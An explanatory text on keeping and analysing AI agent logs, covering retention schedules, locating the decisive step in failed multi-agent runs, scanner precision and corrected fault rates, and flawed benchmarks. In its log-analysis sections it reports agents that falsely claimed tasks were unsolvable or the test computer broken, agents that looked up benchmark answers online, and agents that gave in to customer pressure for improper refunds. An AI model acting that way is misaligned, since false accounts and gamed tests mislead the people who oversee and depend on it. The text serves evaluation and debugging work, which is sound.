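Deletion must also cover backups and any copies that engineers have downloaded. For backups, the shop can encrypt each transcript with a separate key and later destroy every copy of that key, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable.

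### Who can open the logs

Access should depend on a person's job. An accountant needs the refund amounts, and a support manager needs the approvals. An engineer can usually start with a redacted transcript, then ask for the full text of a particular run and give a reason. Strict limits can delay repairs, as Anthropic found when privacy controls slowed its diagnosis of a fault.

The shop should also record who opened or exported which entries, when and why. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording each export as an event in the audit trail. The access log should include searches, because an employee who searches for a neighbour's name may learn something from the list of results without opening a transcript. The access log deters misuse only if someone reviews it, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to edit it.

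Outsiders may need to read a log without keeping a copy. OpenAI provided the 20 million conversations under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant. The shop could let an auditor inspect transcripts under similar controls. But it should test the arrangement first, since an auditor who can't search the transcripts may learn very little.

### How much to keep

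Suppose a large company's agent handles a million runs a day and each transcript takes up 50 KB. That is 50 GB a day, or about 9 TB in six months. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storage costs about $180 a month. Making the text searchable costs more, but the most serious concern may be the damage if someone steals more than 180 million conversations.

A random 1% sample reduces the six-month total to about 90 GB. A fault that affects one run in 10,000 occurs about 100 times a day, so the sample retains one example a day on average. It would contain none on about 37% of days, but engineers would have around 30 examples after a month. For a fault that affects one run in a million, the sample would retain one example every 100 days or so, and the company might not find the fault for months.

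The software must sample whole runs. If it chose each entry separately, a five-entry run like the refund would survive intact only once in 10 billion times. One way to sample whole runs is to base the choice on the run's number, so that every part of the system keeps or drops the same runs.

Sampling works better after a delay. The company could keep every transcript for 30 days, then keep only a random 1% and those from runs that led to a complaint, an error or an override. This takes about 1.8 TB, including 1 KB of metadata for every run over the full six months, plus space for the extra transcripts kept because of complaints, errors or overrides. For a high-risk system, the company should sample only the transcripts and keep the required event logs for every run, because the AI Act's six-month minimum has no exception for sampling.

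### A schedule for the shop

The shop has far fewer runs, so it can afford to keep the transcript of every refund. Once the agent's first few months are over, its schedule might look like this:

| Record | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amounts, approvals and versions | Accountants, support managers, auditors | As long as tax and accounting law requires, often several years |
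| Transcripts of runs with a refund | Engineers who give a reason, auditors | 6 months |
| Other transcripts | Engineers who give a reason | 30 days, then a 1% sample for 6 months |
| Each employee's results on planted test cases | The person who trains reviewers | 3 months, then team totals only |
| Access log | Security staff, auditors | 2 years |
| Passwords and card numbers | Nobody | Never stored |

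Under this schedule, the shop keeps the transcript of the $340 refund until 2 September 2026, well after the first quarter's accounts close. If the customer disputes the refund before then, the shop pauses the deletion and records who ordered the pause, why, and when someone will review it. Without a review date, the shop could easily end up keeping the transcript permanently.

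## Finding the step at which one run failed

When the shop closes its first-quarter accounts in April 2026, an accountant notices that a customer who returned one $40 item received $340. The shop keeps transcripts of refunds for six months, so an engineer can still look for the cause. Researchers call this *failure attribution*, which means identifying the component and step responsible for a failed run. A component is any part of the system that makes its own decisions, such as an agent or a planning module.

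### A procedure for one failed run

The engineer can work in five stages.

1. *Fix the symptom.* The engineer writes down the expected result, a refund of $40, and the actual one, a refund of $340. The expected amount should come from the warehouse record and the shop's rules, not from the agent's own explanation.
2. *Rebuild what each step received.* For the agent, this means the instructions, the customer's message and the search result, exactly as they reached the model. For the employee, it means the approval screen.
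3. *Trace the wrong value backwards.* The shop paid $340 because the employee approved it, and the employee approved it because the agent proposed it. The search had correctly returned both $340 for the order and $40 for the item. The amount therefore first went wrong in the agent's proposal.
4. *Form a hypothesis.* It should be specific enough to turn out false. "The agent got confused" predicts nothing. "The agent used the order total because the search result lists it first" predicts that the agent will do better if the item's price comes first.
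5. *Rerun from the suspected step with one thing changed.* The engineer restores the run to the point just after the search, swaps the two figures and lets the agent continue, using a copy of the payment service that pays nobody. The engineer does this ten times, and another ten times without the swap. If the agent proposes $340 in nine of the unchanged runs and one of the changed ones, the order of the figures is very likely to blame. If the counts are nine and eight, the engineer needs another hypothesis.

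*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates a similar procedure. The program works out the requirements for success from the user's request alone, finds the step where the failure becomes visible, and traces information back from there. It separates the source of an error from the steps that pass it on and from the final symptom. In the refund example, the proposal is the source, the approval passes the error on, and the payment is the symptom. In the last stage, the program asks a model whether a correction would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't rerun anything to check.

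*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that this is not enough, because someone who only reads a transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened to occur alongside it. For example, if the customer had written in capital letters, an engineer might suspect that the angry tone caused the failure. Only reruns with the same message in ordinary type could show whether it did.

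The engineer has to restore the shop's data along with the transcript. If the engineer edits the transcript to show a $40 refund but leaves $340 in the copy of the payment database, the agent faces a contradiction that never arose in the real run. The engineer can then learn little about the original failure from the agent's behaviour.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

The *decisive step* is the step held responsible for a failure, and the answer depends on the rule for choosing it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ^(t) be the same run with a correct action at step t and later steps adjusted to follow from it. For a failed run, the decisive step is then:

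t* = min { t : Z(τ^(t)) = 0 }

The refund run would have succeeded with either a proposal of $40 at step 3 or a rejection at step 4. Step 3 came first, so the agent's proposal is decisive.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead choose the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the error and didn't, the missed check is the decisive step. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, so they blame the verifier. Under this rule, the decisive step in the refund is step 4, because the employee could still have rejected the proposal.

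Chen and colleagues wrote their rule for software components, and applying it to a human checker requires care. The rule assumes the checker could reasonably have detected the error, but nobody could have detected it from a screen that showed only a name and an amount.

The most useful repair may therefore be to the approval screen, which was designed months earlier and isn't a step in the run. A change to the agent's instructions might prevent this particular confusion, but a screen that shows the item's price would also help employees catch other wrong amounts. The engineer can't test the new screen by repeating the approval with employee-118, because people remember what they have seen. The shop can instead show the same proposal to some employees on the old screen and to others on the new one.

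Handoffs between agents complicate the choice further. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which nobody repaired. If one agent's instruction already contains the error and another agent faithfully carries it out, the instruction is the root cause. If a supervising agent had told the refund agent to "refund the whole order", the supervising agent would be at fault instead.

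An engineer can use more than one rule. *Failure as a Process*, a dataset of coding runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues include in their comparison, marks the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and the point after which the agent could no longer recover. For the refund, the engineer could record "error introduced at step 3, check missed at step 4, noticed in April". This record is more useful for deciding on a repair than a single step number, and it shows that the shop went weeks without noticing the error.

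### Results from TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues built a dataset called TraceElephant to test how well software can find the decisive step. They ran three agent systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, a fixed team under a central coordinator, produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44.

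Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. Even with the full trace and a written definition, people often start out with different answers.

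The best method that only read the traces was an AI agent that could look up the inputs and outputs of any step. When it had the correct answer to the original task, as the shop's engineer does, it identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without that answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace. The trace's metadata described the task, the agents' settings and the system's design, and its inputs were everything each component received before acting.

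| What the agent could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Missing information hinders the search for the faulty step far more than the search for the faulty component. An engineer can often guess from the kind of mistake that a web-browsing agent was at fault, but can't tell where the agent went wrong without knowing what it had read.

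Reruns helped a little. The agent picked up to three suspected steps and wrote down what each should have produced. The software then replayed the run, changed the input to one suspected step to steer the component away from the mistake, and continued for three more steps. Accuracy rose to 66.7% for identifying the component and 33.3% for identifying the step, or about six more correct steps in the 220 runs. These reruns test whether behaviour improves over those three steps, but can't show that the correction would have made the whole run succeed. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because longer reruns introduced too much unrelated variation.

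The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the differences between conditions are more informative today than the scores. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy in identifying the failed step also depended on where the error occurred. It was 52% for errors in the last third of the run but only 8% for those in the first third. A bad plan at the start may cause no visible trouble until much later.

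### From Who&When to CoLFA

Serious research on automated attribution began with Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best early methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%.

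The dataset's logs leave out the components' inputs, which made the task harder than it needed to be. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

LongRCA is a newer and harder test, with 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. A typical run continues for 48 steps after the root cause, and 28% of runs continue for more than 100.

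Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested their method, *CoLFA*, and up to ten others on both datasets. CoLFA automates the tracing of values by working back from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names and quotations that recur in earlier steps. It then gives a model the steps it traced in detail, with a brief outline of the rest, and asks once for the decisive step.

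The table compares CoLFA with four of the other methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. "All-at-once" gives the model the whole trace in one request, and "step-by-step" has it read one step at a time until it finds a mistake. CORRECT adds patterns from past errors, and RAFFLES uses several rounds of investigation and checking. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token.

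| Method | Right step, Who&When | Tokens per run | Right step, LongRCA | Tokens per run | Tokens per correct answer, LongRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 17.4% | 8,400 | 1.4% | 52,800 | 3.8 million |
| Step-by-step | 28.8% | 111,100 | 7.6% | 950,000 | 12.4 million |
| CORRECT | 41.3% | 22,700 | 18.9% | 114,500 | 607,000 |
| RAFFLES | 38.6% | 34,600 | 18.3% | 215,900 | 1.2 million |
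| CoLFA | 44.6% | 6,900 | 21.8% | 22,400 | 103,000 |

CoLFA is only slightly more accurate, but it costs much less. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a correct answer on LongRCA costs about 10 cents with CoLFA and $12 with the step-by-step method. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA reached 46.7% on Who&When and 23.6% on LongRCA.

Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Who&When raised the all-at-once method to 28.3% but left CoLFA at 46.2%. A better model therefore compensates for some of the disorder in a raw trace but hardly helps once the trace is well organised. Some of the remaining errors may come from the missing inputs or the labels.

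CoLFA may not be the most accurate method on LongRCA. Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with RCTA, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues published with the dataset. RCTA retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. It found the right step in 24.1% of runs with an older DeepSeek model and 31.5% with Kimi K3. However, Kimi K3 was tested on a 200-run subset that seems somewhat easier, since the older model also scored higher on it.

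On Who&When, the program by Liao and colleagues found the right step in 50% of the runs from automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of those from Magentic-One. Its overall accuracy was about 45%, level with CoLFA's. It worked without the correct answers to the tasks, which Luo and colleagues gave their methods. But it needs several rounds of analysis per run, and its accuracy fell with three newer open-weight models.

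A much smaller program can also be useful. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts each step of a trace into a list of numbers and trains a small neural network to score how likely each step is to be the decisive one. StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds per run on the shorter Who&When traces and generates no text. It found the right step in 29.6% of the runs from automatically assembled teams and 23.0% of those from Magentic-One, well below CoLFA's accuracy.

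StepFinder's top three choices are more promising than its first choice alone. They included the right step in about 60% and 30% of runs for the two kinds of system respectively, or 65% and 35% when Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings for this measure. A company could use StepFinder to cheaply pick out three candidate steps in each of thousands of failed runs, then have a person or a larger model read them. But StepFinder needs labelled failures to learn from. Zhu and colleagues generated more than 4,000 artificial ones and used different settings for each kind of system, so a company would probably have to generate failures and tune the settings for its own agents.

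### Why automated attribution still misses

An error can carry over into later steps, where it is often more obvious. In one LongRCA run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. Later agents copied the figure into the plan and checked the budget. During one check, an agent corrected an unrelated sum for food and activities but left the hotel total unchanged. A reader who starts from the final budget finds the wrong number in many steps, only one of which introduced it.

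Finding the relevant text isn't enough either. In tests of RCTA, the model sometimes chose the wrong step even when the root cause was among the steps retrieved, so better retrieval improved the final answers less than it improved the share of runs in which the root cause was retrieved.

Several different repairs may each save a run, so a method can disagree with the label and still be right. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels by testing each repair. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails, and collected 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. A model read each run, picked one step and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times in all. It did the same five times with the agent's original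 action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

score = (successes with the replacement) / 5 − (successes with the original action) / 5

One run of 44 steps failed because a customer never got a complete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. In seven of those cases, all five reruns succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email, for a score of +80 percentage points. Two other models had the agent look up an overlooked order at step 34. Three of five reruns then succeeded, compared with none without the change, for a score of +60. A benchmark that labelled step 43 as the answer would have marked the repair at step 34 as wrong. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its reruns succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, for a score of −60.

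Across the whole test, agreement with other models was a poor predictor of repair success. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Grok 4.7 ranked first with a score of +51.3 points, though the differences between the models' repair scores were not statistically significant. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

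Human annotators also often disagreed. When two of them independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Experts later reviewed the disagreements and removed the unclear runs, so the final labels are more reliable than the initial ones. Still, a score of 24% looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 40% agreement rate instead of a perfect score.

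An agent may succeed on a rerun by chance. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. At that rate, a run with a useless correction would succeed in a single rerun more than a quarter of the time, but in all five of five reruns only about 0.2% of the time (0.277^5). The rate also differs between steps, as the email example shows, so the unchanged reruns used for comparison should start from the same step as the changed ones.

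Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, which can make the conclusions of a rerun unstable. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids rerunning whole tasks because such reruns are costly and their results are hard to interpret. Short reruns, like those on TraceElephant, reduce this instability but don't show whether the task would have succeeded. In the refund case, the engineer can rerun to the end because only two steps follow the proposal.

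The restored run may also differ from the original in ways nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then compared each restored copy with the original run. The copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. Once the researchers saved the position too, every copy matched the original.

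This test used no AI model, and the final result of the task was the same in every case, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. But checking for them is simple, so the engineer should rerun the original and compare the rerun with the trace before changing anything. An exact match may be impossible with a supplier-hosted model, because the same input can produce different replies. The engineer then has to compare how often each result occurs over repeated runs.

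### What a wrong attribution costs

An engineer who checks a wrong suggestion loses only the time the check takes. Suppose that finding the decisive step by hand takes 27 minutes, as it did on average for Who&When, and that checking a suggested step takes five. The engineer always spends five minutes checking, and another 27 only if the suggestion is wrong. At CoLFA's 45% accuracy on Who&When, the average is 5 + 0.55 × 27, or about 20 minutes, which saves about seven. At its 22% accuracy on LongRCA, the average would be about 26 minutes, which saves only about one.

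A tool's suggestions save time on average only if its accuracy exceeds the time to check a suggestion divided by the time to search by hand, which here is 5/27, or about 19%. Long runs take longer to search by hand, so even a tool with low accuracy may be worthwhile for them if its suggestions are quick to check. The calculation assumes that wrong suggestions don't mislead the engineer, which is optimistic when they come with plausible explanations.

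A wrong suggestion does much more harm if the engineer acts on it without testing it. The real fault remains, the engineer may break an instruction that worked, and the team may close the case. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether CoLFA's answers lead to successful repairs. An engineer should therefore treat its answer as a hypothesis for the fourth stage of the procedure and still carry out the fifth.

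If the shop accepts "step 4" as the whole answer, it may also reprimand employee-118 and leave the approval screen as it was.

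## Finding recurring faults across many runs

The engineer now knows why one customer received $340 instead of $40. The shop also wants to know how many other customers received the wrong amount.

This fault is easy to search for because the shop's log holds the price of the returned goods and the proposed refund in separate fields. A short program can list every logged refund that exceeds the price, with no need for an AI model to read the records. Suppose it checks the 2,000 refunds of the first quarter and finds 12 that exceed the price. The list would miss only cases that the log had left out or recorded wrongly.

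Other faults don't leave such a pair of numbers. The agent might promise a discount the shop doesn't offer, or talk a customer out of a return that the rules allow. Somebody has to read the conversations to find these faults, and the shop has thousands of them. A *scanner* is a program or model that searches logs for a defined pattern. Scanners that use a language model can look for a broken promise however the agent words it.

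### The seven-step pipeline

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. Their example is the set of computer-security puzzles on which models refused key steps.

1. *Define the purpose.* The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores. They wrote down the conditions of the test, such as the agent's tools and instructions, so that nobody would mistake a missing tool for a lack of skill. Agents had attempted 40 puzzles ten times each.
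2. *Prepare a database.* They collected the transcripts, removed empty and incomplete runs, and checked that each model had the same number of runs. (A search for crashes would have to keep the incomplete ones.)
3. *Explore the logs.* They read low-scoring transcripts and tried the keyword search that caught only a few refusals. The guide also suggests reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.
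4. *Refine the question.* "Can we trust the scores?" became "Did agents fail because they refused?" The researchers listed direct signs of refusal, such as "I cannot", and indirect ones, such as drifting to another subject.
5. *Develop a scanner.* They asked a language model to put each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). The model read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes carried on with the puzzle instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its instructions.
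6. *Validate the scanner.* A researcher labelled a quarter of the transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's.
7. *Use the results.* The researchers counted refusals for each model. They could also rerun the attempts in which an agent refused, or test whether refusals predict failure.

In the sixth step, the scanner chose the same category as the researcher for 99.0% of 400 transcripts. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases the scanner flags, and a perfect score is 1. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind the scanner, so it is unclear which one produced these results.

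The disagreements revealed that some agents had abandoned a puzzle and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test computer was broken. The researchers added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again on the same labelled transcripts. The new definition may well be better, but the second test was easier to pass because the researchers had already seen where the scanner went wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating on transcripts that nobody used to refine the definition. The new definition also risks counting an agent as refusing when it correctly reports that a task is unsolvable.

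The scanner is unlikely to score 0.998 on harder questions. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so one researcher could label them alone. If the shop wanted to find rude replies, it would need several people to label the same transcripts, because they would often disagree. It would also have to validate the scanner again whenever the model changed.

Two of the guide's other suggestions would suit a scanner for false promises. The scanner should quote the line in which the agent made the promise, because scanners sometimes report text that isn't in the transcript. Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones would show the shop false alarms but not missed faults.

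### How many flags are right

When a fault is rare, most of a scanner's flags are false alarms, even if the scanner is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a false promise, and the scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 transcripts correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
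| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, a precision of about 15%, because the 5% error rate applies to 99 times as many transcripts as the 90% rate does.

The scanner is still worth running. If an employee takes five minutes to check a transcript, checking all 585 flagged transcripts takes about 49 hours, or 33 minutes for each fault found. Reading transcripts at random would take more than eight hours per fault. But the shop shouldn't let software act on unchecked flags. If the software sent an apology and a voucher for every flag, 495 of the vouchers would go to customers who had received no false promise.

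To improve precision, the shop should reduce false alarms first. Cutting them from 5% to 1% of sound transcripts would leave 189 flags, 48% of them correct. Catching all 100 faults instead of 90 would raise precision only to 17%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This scanner labels 95% of transcripts correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

### Correcting the fault rate

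The scanner flags 5.85% of transcripts, nearly six times the true fault rate of 1%. If the shop knows how often the scanner errs, it can correct the flagged rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' work.

Let θ be the true fault rate and p the share of transcripts that the scanner flags. Let q₁ be its *sensitivity*, the share of faulty transcripts it flags (another name for recall), and q₀ its *specificity*, the share of sound transcripts it leaves alone. Flags come from both faulty and sound transcripts:

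p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, or 1%.

In practice, the shop has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from transcripts that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates affect the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

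Here n is the number of transcripts the scanner reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled sound and faulty ones. With 100 of each, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the shop would know only that the fault rate is between 0% and 6%. With 1,000 sound transcripts and 100 faulty ones, the margin falls to 1.7 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labels on sound transcripts are more useful here than labels on faulty ones. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot sample and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

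For a fault this rare, the correction may not be worth the effort. If employees read 1,000 random transcripts, they would find about ten faults and could put the rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. The formula gives a wider range after at least as much labelling.

A better plan is to read all 585 flagged transcripts and a random sample of 1,000 from the other 9,415. The flagged transcripts contain 90 faults. If the sample contains one, which is about what the shop should expect, the total is probably between 90 and 142, or 0.9% to 1.4% of all transcripts. The work takes about 130 hours, but the shop also learns which 90 customers to contact.

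The formula depends on the scanner making errors at the same rate on the labelled transcripts as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, states this assumption. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that a convenient validation set can give the wrong error rates if some kinds of content are harder to judge, and recommends drawing the validation sample in the same way as the data. If the shop tested its scanner on English conversations in February and began serving French customers in March, it would need new labels.

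An impossible result can reveal that the assumed error rates are wrong. If the scanner flagged only 4% of transcripts, the corrected fault rate would be −1.2%, which is impossible, so either the false-alarm rate must be lower than 5% on these transcripts or the sample was unusual. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small. For a scanner with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 75%, the denominator is 0.05, so the correction multiplies any error in p by 20.

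### A check that flagged nothing

The correction fails completely if a scanner never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case at a company whose agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Software generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages, a language model graded them, and an automatic check passed or failed each one. People then read the same conversations.

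In the first batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that people found. In another batch, it passed all 100 conversations, though people confirmed 23 separate defects in them, so its measured sensitivity was zero. Because it also raised no false alarms, the formula for the true fault rate gives 0/0, and the check's results can't be used to estimate that rate.

The grading model had flagged many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order, but the model could grade only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its reply. It filed 113 of the 114 under tone. The automatic check didn't use the grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

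Zhang and colleagues found that the check did worst on faults that can only be recognized by comparing a reply with earlier parts of the conversation. It did somewhat better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. In one example of the harder kind, a test customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, a grader has to compare the allergy with the cart contents given earlier.

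The title's "one in five" is only a rough guide, since 2 of 9 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 55%. The more reliable lesson is that a company should insert a few known faults and check whether they reach the final report before it trusts a clean result. If the shop's scanner had graded only the agent's last message, it would have passed the $340 refund, because the polite confirmation looks correct until someone compares it with the order search.

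### Flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Log analysis can also show that a test wrongly failed an agent. τ-Bench Airline gives an agent an airline's rules, a customer database and a simulated customer, then compares the agent's actions with an answer key. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs of 13 models on the benchmark's 50 tasks.

They began with tasks that almost no agent passed, and with tasks that more capable models failed more often than weaker ones, since the answer key may be wrong in such cases. They used these cases to write a procedure for deciding whether a failure was the test's fault. A failure qualified only if the agent had followed the airline's written rules and reasonably done what the customer asked, and a conflict or ambiguity in the test best explained the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the procedure, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

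Half of the tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's rules, for example by requiring a cancellation that the rules prohibited. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these last eight, the tool for upgrading a seat changed only the price.

The researchers measured reliability with *pass^5*, the chance that an agent completes a task in all five of five attempts, averaged over the tasks. Removing the flawed tasks raised the models' average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original test had made the agents look about half as reliable as they were on sound tasks. The two averages imply a score of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, which means almost no agent could pass those consistently.

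The correction may favour the agents somewhat, because the procedure considered only failed runs and so could not find tasks on which the test passed bad work. People also disagree about which tasks are flawed. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks by hand, of which 20 were on the researchers' list, so the two teams disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks.

The human check made a large difference. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged flawed, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. GPT-5's precision was 66%, but it would be much lower in a test with fewer flawed tasks. GPT-5 flagged almost half of the sound tasks, and at that rate only about 2% of its flags would be right if 1% of tasks were flawed.

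Kirgis and colleagues also examined how agents responded when the simulated customer pressed them to break the airline's rules, which happened in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Real customers also argue, so a shop choosing a model to handle refunds would want to know about this difference.

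### Leaked examples in a test scaffold

Using the same airline test, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found an error that could make agents look better than they were. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, they ran 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Their scaffold for the airline test came from the benchmark's official code collection and showed the model a few example conversations before each task. They had a language model search the transcripts and discovered that the examples included tasks from the test itself, so the agents had seen some of the answers.

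By then, they had spent about $1,000 on these runs, and they discarded every result from the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues argue that without automated log analysis the flaw would have gone unnoticed. The scores alone would not have revealed it, but a program that compared the example file with the test tasks could have found the overlap before the first run, at almost no cost. Log analysis is most valuable for problems that nobody thought to check for in advance.

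The transcripts from the other tests also showed that in eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that charges the wrong card gets the same zero as one that admits it can't finish the task.

The researchers checked samples of the flags by hand for three of the benchmarks and found precision of 87% (49 flags), 94% (36 flags) and 100% (31 flags). They didn't measure recall, because finding missed cases in long transcripts takes far more work. We can therefore be fairly confident that most of the reported behaviour occurred, but the counts may be too low. The correction formula can't be used to adjust them, because it requires the scanner's recall (sensitivity).

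### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs in 2025

A live service usually has no known correct answers to check its outputs against, so its operator may first hear of a fault from users. In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

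| Bug | Began | Effect | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 4 to 16 September on most platforms |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 and 12 September |

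The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, but the share of requests misrouted could have been much smaller. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The chances weren't independent, though, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

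The third bug was the hardest to find. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related error. The following August, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in a program that prepares the model's code to run on Google's TPU chips. The symptoms changed with batch size and with whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

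Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis:

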